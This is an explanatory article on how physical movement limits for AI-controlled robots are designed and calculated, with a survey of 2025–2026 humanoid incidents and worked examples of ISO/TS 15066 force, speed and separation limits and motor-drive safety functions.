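# Physical movement limits on robots run by AI: how they are built and checked, and how one wrong parameter can remove them

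## What a movement limit is, and what is known about recent robot incidents

A movement limit is a bound on a machine's force, torque, speed, position or area of travel that its designers intend it never to cross. Lifts, cranes and factory robots have had such limits for decades. They are harder to get right for embodied AI, meaning AI systems that move a physical machine such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a drone. A conventional welding robot repeats one path, which an engineer can check before anybody goes near the machine. A robot controlled by a neural network works out its movements as it goes. Nobody can list them all beforehand, so its limits have to hold for outputs that no one has seen yet. John Keilman of the Wall Street Journal reports, in an article that Mint carried in 2026, that the industry calls the older robots "deterministic" and humanoids "probabilistic".

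### How a command reaches a motor

When a humanoid robot's owner tells it to pick up a cup, its learned controller, a neural network trained to turn sensor data or instructions into movements, receives the instruction, the camera images and the measured angle of each joint. The controller outputs a set of targets, often one desired angle per joint, typically tens of times a second. Motion software, which is ordinary code on the robot's main computer, smooths these targets into a path the joints can follow and may limit values to a stored range. It sends the result to the motor drives, the electronics that feed current to the motors. Each drive has a small processor that compares the target with the measured position and corrects the current, commonly thousands of times a second. The motor is the actuator, the device that produces the movement.

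Many legged robots use a simple rule to turn a target angle into a torque:

torque = k_p × (target angle − measured angle) − k_d × joint speed

Here k_p and k_d are stored numbers that set how stiffly the joint pulls towards its target and how strongly it damps its own motion. As an invented example, suppose k_p is 100 newton metres per radian and a joint at rest is half a radian (about 29 degrees) from its target. The controller then commands a torque of 50 newton metres. If someone has typed 1,000 instead of 100, the same target from the network produces a command of 500 newton metres, and only a separate cap on torque or current, or the motor's limited strength, keeps the joint from receiving that torque. An ordinary network output can therefore cause a violent movement.

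### Four places for a limit

The most basic movement limits are mechanical, such as a steel stop that blocks a joint, a clutch that slips, or a motor too weak to do much harm. These work even with every computer switched off. The motor drive can also limit movement by capping current, as can a safety controller, a separate computer that runs only safety functions and can stop the machine whatever the main computer commands. Engineers can build and assess such parts to a stated level of reliability.

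The third place for a limit is ordinary software. The motion software may hold a maximum speed, or the maker may add a safety filter, which sits between the learned controller and the motors and alters or blocks commands that would break a limit. Such software can use information that a single drive lacks, such as the hand's distance from a table, but it tends to run on the same computer as the code it is meant to limit. The last place is the AI model itself. Its developers can penalise fast or forceful movements during training, and its users can write "keep away from people" into the instructions. These measures give the model a tendency, perhaps a strong one, to behave as intended, but they don't guarantee it in situations unlike those in the training data.

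A limit catches only the faults that arise before it on the path from network to motor. A speed cap in the motion software will catch a wild target from the network, but not a drive with the wrong stiffness. A steel stop limits the movement in both cases, but only at the end of the joint's travel, and the robot may hit a person before then. So makers combine these limits. Amit Goel of the chip designer Nvidia told Keilman that a humanoid's "safety brain" and "functional brain" have to exchange information often and in detail. This reduces needless stops, but the two computers become less independent as one relies more on the other's data.

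People often call a limit "hard-coded" to suggest that it is dependable, but the word has three different meanings. The limit may be physically fixed, like the height of a doorway, so that changing it takes tools and a new part. It may be set in protected firmware, the software stored in a device's own electronics. A car maker can lock a top speed this way, so that only someone with the maker's key or password can raise it. Or the limit may just be written in a file, which is what programmers usually mean. A text editor is then enough to change it, and a routine update can overwrite it by accident. Even in protected firmware, a person chose and entered the value, so it can be wrong, and the protection will keep the wrong value in place.

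### Parameters, safety functions and two sorts of failure

A parameter is a stored value that software reads to determine its behavior, such as the temperature set on a thermostat. The configuration is the full set of parameters loaded on one machine. Two phones of the same model can behave differently because their owners chose different settings. A safety function is a function of the control system, such as turning off a microwave oven when the door opens, whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Engineers therefore build and assess it to a stated reliability. The safe state is the condition a machine goes into when something goes wrong. A lawnmower's blade, for example, stops when the user lets go of the handle. For most fixed machines, the safe state is to stand still with the power off, but a two-legged robot falls over if it loses power.

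Engineers also classify failures by their origin. In a random hardware failure, a component breaks down at an unpredictable time, though the maker can estimate how many in a thousand will fail in a year. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in design, software or configuration and recurs whenever the same conditions do. A wrong parameter is a failure of this kind. Two computers that check each other give good protection against a broken component, but they won't detect a wrong maximum speed if both have loaded it.

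### The public record of 2025 and 2026

The best-known footage of a humanoid out of control began to circulate at the start of May 2025. It shows an H1, a 1.8-metre, 47-kilogram robot from the Chinese company Unitree Robotics, hanging from a crane at a test site while two men watch. In *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*, Ngo (2025) reports that the robot flailed its arms and legs, knocked over equipment and forced the men back, until one of them regained control by adjusting the support. Nobody was hurt, according to the technology site Notebookcheck, which suspected a programming error but noted that this was not officially confirmed. heise online's *Malfunction* also called a code error probable. *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, states more definitely that badly tuned algorithms caused the thrashing as they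 tried to rebalance the robot, and that the episode ended with a complete power shutdown. The entry is labelled "AI generated", and its account of the ending conflicts with Ngo's.

A second H1 did much the same in July 2025 at REK, a robot-combat company, and brought down the crane it was hanging from. *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) quotes an explanation from REK's Cix Liv: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground." A policy here is a learned controller. If it has learned to balance on a floor, its corrections depend on the floor pushing back. In mid-air they achieve nothing, and the network may keep producing more of them. Liv did not spell out that mechanism, and no one has independently verified the clip, which some viewers took for a publicity stunt. If his account is right, every value stored in the robot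 could have been correct. The robot in the May footage was also hanging, so the same explanation may apply, but nobody who was present has publicly said so.

A video that spread in late December 2025 shows a Unitree G1, a smaller model, kicking an engineer while copying a person's movements in real time. The engineer went down in pain. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* collects press reports of the incident, each with an AI-generated comment. One comment attributes the kick to a technical delay, and another to an error in measuring distance. These faults have different remedies, and neither comment cites a source for its explanation.

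A robot and an elderly spectator collided in the lobby of a shopping mall in Chengdu on 3 February 2026. Both fell, and the spectator went to hospital for treatment. Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding*, citing Yonhap and the local outlet Gupai News, reports that witnesses said the spectator ran into the robot while trying to avoid it. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* describes the event as a malfunction or a failure to operate safely, but gives no technical cause. If the witnesses are right, the robot may not have malfunctioned.

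Something similar happened in early 2026, when a dancing robot at a branch of the hot pot chain Haidilao in Cupertino, California, swept dishes and chopsticks off a table. Three members of staff ducked its swinging arms while one of them tried to reach its control app (Ngo, 2026, *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware*). An employee said that someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance mode; The Daily Beast quotes the employee as saying that someone "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space". The company said that staff had moved the robot closer to a table at a guest's request and that the limited space affected its movement (Min, 2026, *Dancing robot performance goes awry, sending plates and chopsticks flying*). ThePrint adds that the company denied the robot was "malfunctioning or out of control". The two accounts are broadly compatible, and in both the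 robot did what somebody had told it to do. Neither mentions any limit that adjusted the force of the dance to the space available.

Children have been hurt in the same way. In March 2026 a dancing humanoid in a Shaanxi shopping mall hit a child in the face with its arm. The AI-generated account in the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) states that the robot continued its routine because it had not detected the child. On 1 June a humanoid at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang, kicked a boy in the abdomen during a martial-arts routine. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* reports that the robot was probably a G1, that there were no clear barriers, and that the exact cause was not established. The boy was not seriously injured. NDTV reports that his mother complained that staff were slow to respond.

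Robot makers say in Keilman's article that they know of no one whom a humanoid has seriously hurt or killed. On 12 November 2025, a robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei. Chinese newspapers took up the case in August 2026. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* reports that she lost four teeth and needed three stitches, and doctors could not promise that the scar would heal fully. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) calls her seriously injured. Most people would agree, so the makers' statement is best read as a report of what they had heard by early summer.

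The Xiangyang case also has the fullest account of who blamed what. The museum said the operator misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. In 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), the girl's mother describes surveillance footage in which the robot took two steps forward and swung its leg while her daughter stood still. She said she had repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications and training records, the robot's operating logs and an investigation report, and that none of the parties had produced any of them. The exhibition company that ran the show told reporters that the robot was Unitree's. Museums often buy Unitree machines and have them programmed further for shows, according to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a report in the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊). It is unclear whether anyone had done so here. According to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解*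 (2026), when reporters asked, the company replied only that it provides operating services. The parties have since settled, so a court is unlikely to rule on the cause.

An amusement-park manager told 中国新闻周刊 that his staff prevent such kicks by allowing no large, fast movements while a robot is interacting with children, and by clearing the area before any big move. He said that the trade has no common standard and that these precautions depend on self-discipline. They serve as limits on speed and area of travel, but only when staff remember them, because the robot does not enforce them.

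In August 2026, a humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing fell on its back and thrashed on the exhibition floor while several engineers tried to hold it down. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* reports that its remote-control connection had failed and that the operators struggled to power it down. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* attributes the lost link only to "reports". A lost link would explain the lack of control better than the thrashing. Radio links often fail, so a designer has to decide beforehand what safe state the robot should enter when that happens. The footage would fit a missing or unsuitable safe state, but also a robot trying to stand up or a fault unrelated to the link. In September, another video showed a humanoid kicking the remote control out of its engineer's hand, and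 Khaama Press reported that neither the authorities nor the developers had announced a cause.

As of early October 2026, no maker, operator or regulator appears to have published a technical investigation of any of these incidents. Viral footage does not show whether a parameter was at fault, because a wrong stiffness value, a network running in conditions absent from its training, a broken sensor and a mistaken tap on a phone can all make a robot's limbs flail in the same way. An investigator would need the configuration loaded at the time, the software version, and a log of the network's commands and the motors' movements to tell these causes apart, which is roughly what the mother in Xiangyang asked for.

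Accidents with industrial robots are somewhat better documented, because workplace injuries can bring in a regulator. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* reproduces an entry from OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, on an accident in February 2019. A worker troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed the interlocked door, and the arm struck the worker. The entry does not give the arm's speed or force settings. Documented cases of a single wrong number causing a machine to exceed its limits have to be sought in aviation and spaceflight, where official investigators recover and publish the stored values.

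## How the permitted force, speed and distance are calculated

For a robot arm that works beside people without a fence, engineers start with the force that a part of the body can take before it hurts. They convert that force into a speed limit that the robot can store and apply. If the robot has to move faster, they calculate how far away people must be for it to stop before it reaches them.

Most of these calculations are based on ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization. It gives force and pressure limits for different regions of the human body.

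### Measuring the onset of pain

Many of the limits come from experiments at the University of Mainz on about 100 healthy adults. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) describes the procedure on its web page *Pain threshold map*. The researchers held each volunteer still with aids such as vacuum mattresses and pressed a plunger against 29 points on the body. The plunger had a rounded square end of 14 by 14 millimetres, and its force rose by 2 to 5 newtons per second. The volunteer pushed a button when the feeling of pressure turned into pain. The experiments produced about 9,000 usable readings.

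The specification sets the limit at the third quartile of the readings, the value below which three quarters of them lie, according to Behrens and Pliske (2019) in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, a report from the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF. A contact exactly at the limit would therefore already be slightly painful for about three in four people like the volunteers. Pain serves here as an early warning of injury. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, cite earlier work in which injury began at about three times the force that caused slight pain, but they note that nobody has fully explained how pain and injury are linked.

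Behrens and Pliske repeated part of the Mainz experiment with the same device and a control group of ten. At most points, their volunteers reported pain at much lower pressures. Their data gave a limit of 40 newtons per square centimetre for the abdomen, compared with 140 in the specification. The total forces in the two experiments were much closer, which suggests that the teams measured or processed pressure differently, not that one group was more sensitive. The group was small, but a 2019 South Korean study had results close to the Fraunhofer ones. Behrens and Pliske concluded that the Mainz pressure limits do not represent people's actual pain thresholds.

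The force limits, on which the speed calculation depends, come from more varied sources. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace the specification's thresholds partly to research at Mainz and partly to older German recommendations, which aimed to keep the risk of minor injury low. Behrens and Pliske call most of the force limits provisional, because no complete and verified set existed when the committee published them.

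The provisional values are still in use. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated the specification into its second part. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new texts chapter by chapter and finds that the body-region limits in Annex M have kept their values. Zanella and colleagues also describe them as unchanged. Annex M is "informative", meaning that it is guidance rather than a requirement. But the binding text refers to it, and a new clause requires the companies that install robots to measure contact forces and pressures. The values therefore have more authority than they did in 2016, though the standard contains no stronger evidence for them.

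### Clamping and brief impact

Under the specification, a robot makes quasi-static contact when it traps a body part, such as a hand against a table, and transient contact when it knocks the body part aside. In transient contact, the body part can recoil and the contact lasts less than half a second. Zanella and colleagues explain that people tolerate more force when it is brief, so the permitted force is at least twice as high as for quasi-static contact. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons (roughly the weight of 14 kilograms) in quasi-static contact and 280 newtons in transient contact.

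Setting the impact limit at twice the clamping limit is convenient, but measurements support it only for some parts of the body. Behrens and Pliske struck volunteers with a padded or metal-tipped pendulum, raising its speed step by step until the person said "stop". The ratio of impact limit to clamping limit ranged from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at a forefinger joint. It was 2 on the chest muscle but 1.2 on the breastbone, where the limits were 90 newtons for clamping and 110 for impact. If 110 newtons is right for the breastbone, a robot limited to 280 newtons will hurt most people it hits there.

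It can also be unclear which limit applies. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on rival readings of the specification, considers a robot that presses someone against an obstacle, detects the contact and withdraws at once. This is clamping under one definition, because the person could not move away, but an impact under another, because the contact was brief. Two competent engineers could therefore permit forces that differ by a factor of two for the same robot.

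### From a force to a speed

The formula treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The masses are the robot (m_R) and the body part it hits (m_H), and the spring, of stiffness k, represents the soft tissue. As the tissue compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. Compression and force both peak when the two are moving at the same speed.

Conservation of momentum gives that common speed, and from it the energy that has gone into the tissue, which is ½μv². Here v is the speed at which robot and person approach each other, and μ is a combined mass:

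μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R)

A spring under a force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the permitted speed:

v = F / √(μk)

The specification derives the same result by assuming that the body absorbs all the energy lost in the collision. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary. The formula is the same whether the robot bounces off or stays in contact, because the force has already peaked by then.

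Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's table of body values. For the chest it gives a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, or 25,000 newtons per metre, and a mass of 40 kilograms. For the robot, the specification uses half the mass of the moving parts plus the payload, meaning the gripper and whatever it holds. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram payload therefore counts as 12 kilograms. The combined mass μ is then 9.23 kilograms, and the permitted speed is

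v = 280 / √(9.23 × 25,000) = 0.58 metres per second

which is less than half of walking pace. In this model the chest gives way by about 11 millimetres, and the force peaks some 30 milliseconds after first contact. A learned controller that outputs thirty targets a second has time for about one of them before the peak. The robot therefore has to be slow enough already when it touches the person.

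Suppose the arm now picks up a heavier part, which brings the payload, including the gripper, to 10 kilograms, but the stored payload is still 2 kilograms. The arm's real effective mass is 20 kilograms, and μ is 13.3 kilograms. The software accepts the wrong payload, as it would many other wrong values, and correctly enforces a limit of 0.58 metres per second when the limit should be 0.49. At 0.58 metres per second, the chest receives about 336 newtons, a fifth over the permitted force. Based on the Fraunhofer figure of 110 newtons for pain at the breastbone and the rough threefold ratio between pain and injury, bruising might start at about this force.

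The table below applies the formula to the same arm with the correct 2-kilogram payload. The first three columns of figures come from the table in Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, and the speeds are calculated from them. The free-impact speeds use twice the clamping force, except for the face, where doubling would be hard to justify. The last column is for a trapped body part and uses the clamping force. It treats the human mass as infinite, as Zanella and colleagues recommend, because a trapped part cannot recoil.

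| Body region | Clamping limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Speed, free to recoil (m/s) | Speed, trapped (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 40 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 40 | 2 | 1.22 | 0.23 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.35 | 0.15 |

The permitted speed depends heavily on the surroundings. A robot arm may strike a person's hand at 1.35 metres per second in mid-air, because the hand is light and moves away easily. If the hand is on a table top, the limit is a ninth of that. An engineer who knows the workplace can tell which limit applies near the table. A robot that chooses its own movements in somebody's kitchen would have to work out which one applies, or keep to the lower limit everywhere.

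Both masses in the formula are effective masses, which cannot be found by weighing. The human masses describe how much of the body takes part in the collision. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms but counts as 2 because part of the upper arm moves with it. A thigh weighs about 9.8 kilograms but counts as 75, the weight of the whole body, because a standing person's leg cannot recoil.

The robot's effective mass changes with its posture and with the direction of the blow. An arm stretched out straight resists a push along its length with much more mass than a push from the side. The exact expression is

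1/m_R = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u

where u is the direction of impact, M describes the inertia felt at the joints and J relates the speeds of the joints to the speed of the contact point. Both M and J vary as the arm moves. The half-the-mass rule replaces all this with one number. Experiments that Zanella and colleagues cite found the rule often too cautious, which makes robots needlessly slow. In postures where the true effective mass is larger than the rule's figure, however, the permitted speed comes out too high.

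Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose using software to lower the effective mass. Their controller makes the arm yield to a push as though it were lighter, which allowed higher speeds within the limits in their simulations of two arms. But if the controller failed or reacted too late in those first 30 milliseconds, the arm would hit the person with its full physical mass at a speed permitted for a lighter arm.

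### Keeping people at a distance

A robot that moves too fast for safe contact has to stop before a person can reach it. The specification's method for this is speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track how far away people are, and the robot slows or stops when somebody comes closer than a protective distance S:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the human approach: how far the person can walk before the robot has come to rest. It is the person's speed multiplied by the sum of the reaction time and the braking time. Unless the system measures how fast people are moving, the designer has to assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.
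- S_r is how far the robot travels during the reaction time, before it begins to brake.
- S_s is the stopping distance, which the robot covers while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance: how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor notices it.
- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and of the robot.

In an invented example, an arm moves towards a person at 1 metre per second. The system needs 0.1 seconds to react and the arm needs another 0.3 to brake. In those 0.4 seconds the person walks 0.64 metres. The arm covers 0.10 metres before braking and, if it slows evenly, 0.15 while braking. Adding 0.12 metres for intrusion, 0.05 for error in the person's position and 0.01 for error in the arm's gives a protective distance of 1.07 metres.

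The person's walking makes up 60 per cent of that distance, so it is very sensitive to time. If a heavier load increases the braking time to 0.45 seconds, the distance should be about 1.39 metres. A system still using the old braking time would let people come 32 centimetres too close. A robot that can topple also needs extra room for its fall.

Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition places the separation formula in Annex L, which is binding, unlike the pain limits in Annex M. They expect separation monitoring or ordinary fences will often suit fast applications better than limits on contact force.

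### Children, heads, sharp objects and humanoids

The force at which pain begins varies widely, even among healthy adults. In Behrens and Pliske's breastbone impact tests, it ranged from 15 to 240 newtons. Lucas and colleagues list age, sex and body mass among the factors that earlier studies have linked to the pain threshold, with older people tending to feel pain at lower forces. Still, the limits seem to keep healthy adults from serious harm. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact* (2022) reports that volunteers began to feel pain below the specification's limits but reached the most pain they would bear only above them. Very few of those who reached that point had even minor bruising.

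The limits are not based on any such data for children, and the formula can mislead anyone who tries to adapt it. If an engineer replaces the adult chest mass of 40 kilograms with 10 and changes nothing else, the permitted speed for the example arm rises from 0.58 to 0.76 metres per second, because a lighter body recoils more easily. The arithmetic is right, but the higher speed is not justified unless the engineer also knows a child's force limit and tissue stiffness, and allows for the child being knocked over. The separation formula has a similar gap. A child who runs at 3 metres per second needs a protective distance of 1.63 metres in the example above, instead of 1.07.

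Children are also shorter, so an arm at the height of an adult's chest may be level with a child's face. At the speed permitted for the chest, the example arm would strike a face with about 286 newtons, more than four times the adult limit of 65. A humanoid kicked a five-year-old in the face at a show in Xiangyang, but nobody has published the speed or effective mass of its leg. Under these figures, the speed limit for contact with an adult's face would be 0.18 metres per second even for a foot with an effective mass of only 3 kilograms, far slower than any kick. The 2025 edition would not have applied to that show anyway, since Hartmann and colleagues list consumer products and service robots for the public among its exclusions.

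For industrial robots, the new edition requires a specific risk assessment of contact with the head and face. Pain is a poor guide there, because a blow can damage an eye or a tooth at a force that an arm would tolerate. The doctors advising Behrens and Pliske ruled out any tests on the neck muscle, since a load might affect nearby nerves that control vital functions. In their report, Behrens and Pliske estimated the limits for that muscle by scaling up from the jaw muscle.

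When a sharp object touches a person over a small area, the permitted force is the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area. As Behrens and Pliske explain, this force grows with area only until it reaches the force limit, and then stays level. The specification's clamping limits are 120 newtons per square centimetre for the breastbone and 140 newtons for the chest as a whole. Doubling the area from 1 to 2 square centimetres therefore raises the permitted force from 120 to 140 newtons, or by about a sixth. Zanella and colleagues infer that the same doubling lets the robot move twice as fast, which seems to overstate the gain.

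In newer measurements, Lucas and colleagues pressed square plungers of three sizes against the arms and hands of eleven men. Just above the elbow, pain began on average at 20 newtons with the 7-millimetre plunger, 64 with the 14-millimetre one and 32 with the 24-millimetre one. A curve that rises with plunger size and then levels off would not predict the drop for the largest plunger, and the researchers leave the cause to further study. Eleven men are too few to set new limits, but the Mainz researchers used the middle size, which required the most force to cause pain.

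All these plungers had blunt faces, so the results do not show how much force drives a screwdriver through skin. The same arm may be acceptable with a padded gripper but dangerous with a blade. According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 edition therefore no longer classifies robots as collaborative, only particular applications. If a robot run by AI picks up whatever an instruction calls for, its application can change from one minute to the next. The payload and contact area then change too, and a person or a system has to update both values.

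The calculation is even harder to apply to a humanoid, because the specification's rule for effective mass suits an arm bolted to a floor or table. If the 47-kilogram Unitree H1 walked into somebody's chest with its whole mass behind the contact, the formula would limit it to 0.38 metres per second, under a third of ordinary walking pace. The robot's elbows, knees, head and fingers would each need their own figures for mass, shape and speed, in every posture. The robot could also trap a person between its arm and chest, or press on several parts of the person's body at once, whereas the pain measurements applied force to only one point at a time.

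*Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation* (Automation World, 2026) argues that makers rarely apply the existing force and pressure limits to humanoids, and that these limits would cover only part of the risk anyway. Its author, David Brandt, is chief technology officer of Universal Robots, which sells robot arms and so competes with humanoid makers. Even so, he is right that the limits are incomplete, because they are based on pain thresholds and don't address a robot losing its balance.

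## Limits built into the body, the motor drives and a safety controller

A calculated speed or force limit protects people only if some part of the robot enforces it. Limits built into the body are the hardest to remove but the crudest, because they stay the same whether the robot is folding a towel or standing next to a child.

### Stops, motors and gears

A mechanical stop, often fitted with a rubber buffer, limits only a joint's position. The joint can reach the stop at full speed, and the stop must then absorb the arm's energy. At 1 metre per second, an arm with an effective mass of 12 kilograms carries 6 joules, and a buffer that compresses by 10 millimetres must push back with 600 newtons on average. A hand between the arm and the buffer would take a similar force, more than four times the limit for a trapped hand. Stops also reduce the arm's reach. On some industrial arms, an installer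 can bolt stops on in several positions, but this takes time, so stops suit a robot that does the same job for months.

A weak motor limits steady force. If the shoulder motor of a half-metre arm can produce only 20 newton metres, the hand can press with at most 40 newtons, however wrong the command. A moving arm can hit much harder than that because of its momentum. In *TriFinger*, Wüthrich, Widmaier and colleagues (2020) describe a three-fingered research robot whose motors can handle objects of up to a few hundred grams. Two robots of a closely related version moved at random for a week, their fingers hitting objects and each other, and nothing broke. Yet TriFinger's small motors can throw light objects several metres.

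Many motors can briefly produce several times their rated torque, because the rating depends on heat and a winding takes time to overheat. Wüthrich and colleagues prevent overheating with software that cuts any torque command that is too high. Replacing that software would remove the limit without changing the motor.

Electrical components can cap torque more firmly, because torque is roughly proportional to current. A power supply can deliver only so much current, and its voltage limits the motor's speed. A fuse is too slow to help in a collision, because it may carry twice its rated current for several seconds before it melts. A circuit that compares the current with a value set by a soldered resistor can act within microseconds, and no software update can change that value. But the circuit allows the same torque in every task, so a robot that can lift a full pot can push a person just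 as hard with an empty hand.

Gears let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb by trading speed for torque, but they can also make a collision much worse. The blog post *Motor Physics* (2024), by an employee of the robot maker 1X, illustrates this with a 3-kilogram wheel, 0.4 metres in radius, that turns at 5 radians per second until a lever on it hits a fixed block. The wheel carries 3 joules. In a second version, two wheels of half the mass each replace the single wheel, and one drives the other through a 10:1 gear, making it spin ten times as fast. The lever hits the block at the same speed as before, but the collision has to absorb about 150 joules. With a 100:1 gear, the figure is 15,000 joules.

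Nearly all of that energy is in the fast wheel. A gear of ratio N multiplies the motor's inertia, its resistance to changes in speed, by the square of N:

inertia at the joint = N² × inertia of the motor

Suppose the spinning part of a motor has an inertia of 0.0001 kilogram square metres. Behind a 100:1 gear, it adds 1 kilogram square metre at the joint. This adds 4 kilograms to the effective mass of a hand half a metre from the joint, which lowers the permitted contact speed. Behind a 10:1 gear, the same motor adds only 40 grams.

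The 15,000-joule figure is an extreme case, because a real motor's rotor is much smaller than a 1.5-kilogram wheel 80 centimetres across. The comparison also leaves out a drawback of low gearing. To lift the same load, a motor behind a 10:1 gear must produce ten times the torque of one behind a 100:1 gear, so it tends to be larger, heavier or hotter. The author acknowledges that most motors are too weak for low gearing, and adds that 1X spent a decade developing stronger ones.

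### Clutches, springs and tendons

A slip clutch connects the motor to the limb and lets go above a set torque. In a collision this disconnects the spinning motor, so the person feels only the limb. But if the clutch slips while the arm is raised, the arm and its load drop, so the clutch must hold the heaviest load the robot has to lift. Holding 8 kilograms at a distance of 0.6 metres takes 47 newton metres. With an empty hand, the robot can use all of that torque to press on a person. At full reach, the resulting force is 78 newtons. When the arm is bent and the hand is only 0.3 metres from the shoulder, it is 157 newtons, which exceeds the 140-newton limit for a trapped hand.

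A compliant joint has a spring between the motor and the limb. The spring gives way first in a collision, so the force rises more slowly and the control system has more time to react. But the spring also stores energy, so if an obstacle holding the limb back suddenly moves, the spring can fling the limb forward faster than the motor could. An arm with springs also tends to wobble, which makes it harder to position accurately.

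In a tendon drive, the motors pull on cords, much as forearm muscles pull on tendons to move the fingers. This lets the designer place the motors further up the limb or in the trunk, which keeps the moving parts light. The cords stretch and wear, so they need maintenance that a rigid gearbox may not.

### A home humanoid designed for soft contact

NEO, a household humanoid from 1X, combines several of these measures. The company's specification page, *NEO*, lists a height of 1.68 metres, a weight of 30 kilograms, low-inertia tendon drives, a soft polymer body and joints without pinch points. 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) gives the hands' gear ratios as about 5:1 to 15:1, while 100:1 and 200:1 are common in other robot hands. A person can move a finger by pushing on it, and the company's footage shows the hand yielding to a hammer blow and a closing drawer. All these figures and demonstrations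 come from 1X itself.

The robot is gentle for its size, but 1X says it can lift 70 kilograms. In a suitable posture, a robot that strong could push with nearly 700 newtons, about five times the clamping limit for an adult chest. Low inertia softens a blow but does little against a steady squeeze, which depends on motor torque, so something else has to limit that torque when a person is in the way.

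NEO's hands have a listed top speed of 8 metres per second. Under the formula in ISO/TS 15066, a chest impact at that speed would be acceptable only if the combined mass of robot and body part were 49 grams or less. Each hand has 25 separate movements and a forearm full of motors, so it weighs far more than that. NEO would have to move its hands much more slowly near people to stay within the pain limits.

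1X also states a head injury criterion (HIC) of less than 250. Crash-test engineers calculate this number from the acceleration of a dummy's head, in multiples of gravity:

HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × (average acceleration between t₁ and t₂)^2.5

They choose the start and end times, t₁ and t₂, that give the highest result. US car-safety rules allow 700 for an adult dummy. A steady acceleration of 49 times gravity for 15 milliseconds gives about 250. For a head of 4.4 kilograms, that is a force of about 2,100 newtons, more than thirty times the ISO/TS 15066 clamping limit for the face. A robot could therefore meet the HIC figure and still break someone's nose. The criterion is meant for brain injury from sudden acceleration, so it also misses a slow squeeze, which hardly accelerates the head. 1X gives no impact speed with its figure, so the figure is hard to compare with anyone else's.

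Soft joints do not help much if the robot falls. If NEO toppled stiffly, like a plank, it would release about 250 joules, and its head would hit the floor at roughly 7 metres per second. Soft joints also do not make it safe for the robot to hold a knife. 1X says a fingertip can exert up to 45 newtons. On a blade tip of one square millimetre, that is 4,500 newtons per square centimetre, nearly forty times the clamping limit for the breastbone. The company also shows the hand pouring tea from a kettle, and hot water can scald someone however slowly the robot moves. The battery holds 842 watt-hours, or about 3 million joules, which a fire could release even if no joint moved.

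### Safety functions in the motor drive

A robot that must be strong for one task and gentle for the next needs adjustable limits. IEC 61800-5-2, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines safety functions that a motor drive can provide. The table lists those most relevant to robot arms.

| Function | What the drive does | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Safe torque off | Stops supplying the motor with power that could turn it | A moving arm coasts and a raised arm falls |
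| Safely limited speed | Keeps the motor below a stored speed, usually by stopping it if it goes over | The arm can still press hard while moving slowly |
| Safely limited position | Keeps the motor within a stored range | The arm can hit someone inside the range |
| Safely limited torque | Keeps the motor below a stored torque | A fast arm still strikes with its momentum |

Safe torque off is the simplest and most dependable of these functions. To turn a typical robot motor, the drive must switch six transistors on and off in a precise, rapid pattern, which produces a rotating magnetic field. Safe torque off blocks the signals to the transistors, commonly through two separate circuits. A single broken transistor can't recreate the pattern, so the motor can't keep turning.

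If two transistors fail in the worst combination, a motor with permanent magnets may jerk once before it comes to rest. It turns by at most half a turn divided by the number of pairs of magnetic poles, or 36 degrees for a motor with five pairs. Behind a 100:1 gear, the joint moves by about a third of a degree. Behind a 10:1 gear, it moves by 3.6 degrees, and a hand 0.6 metres from the joint travels nearly 4 centimetres. Low gearing makes collisions milder, but in this rare case it makes the movement larger.

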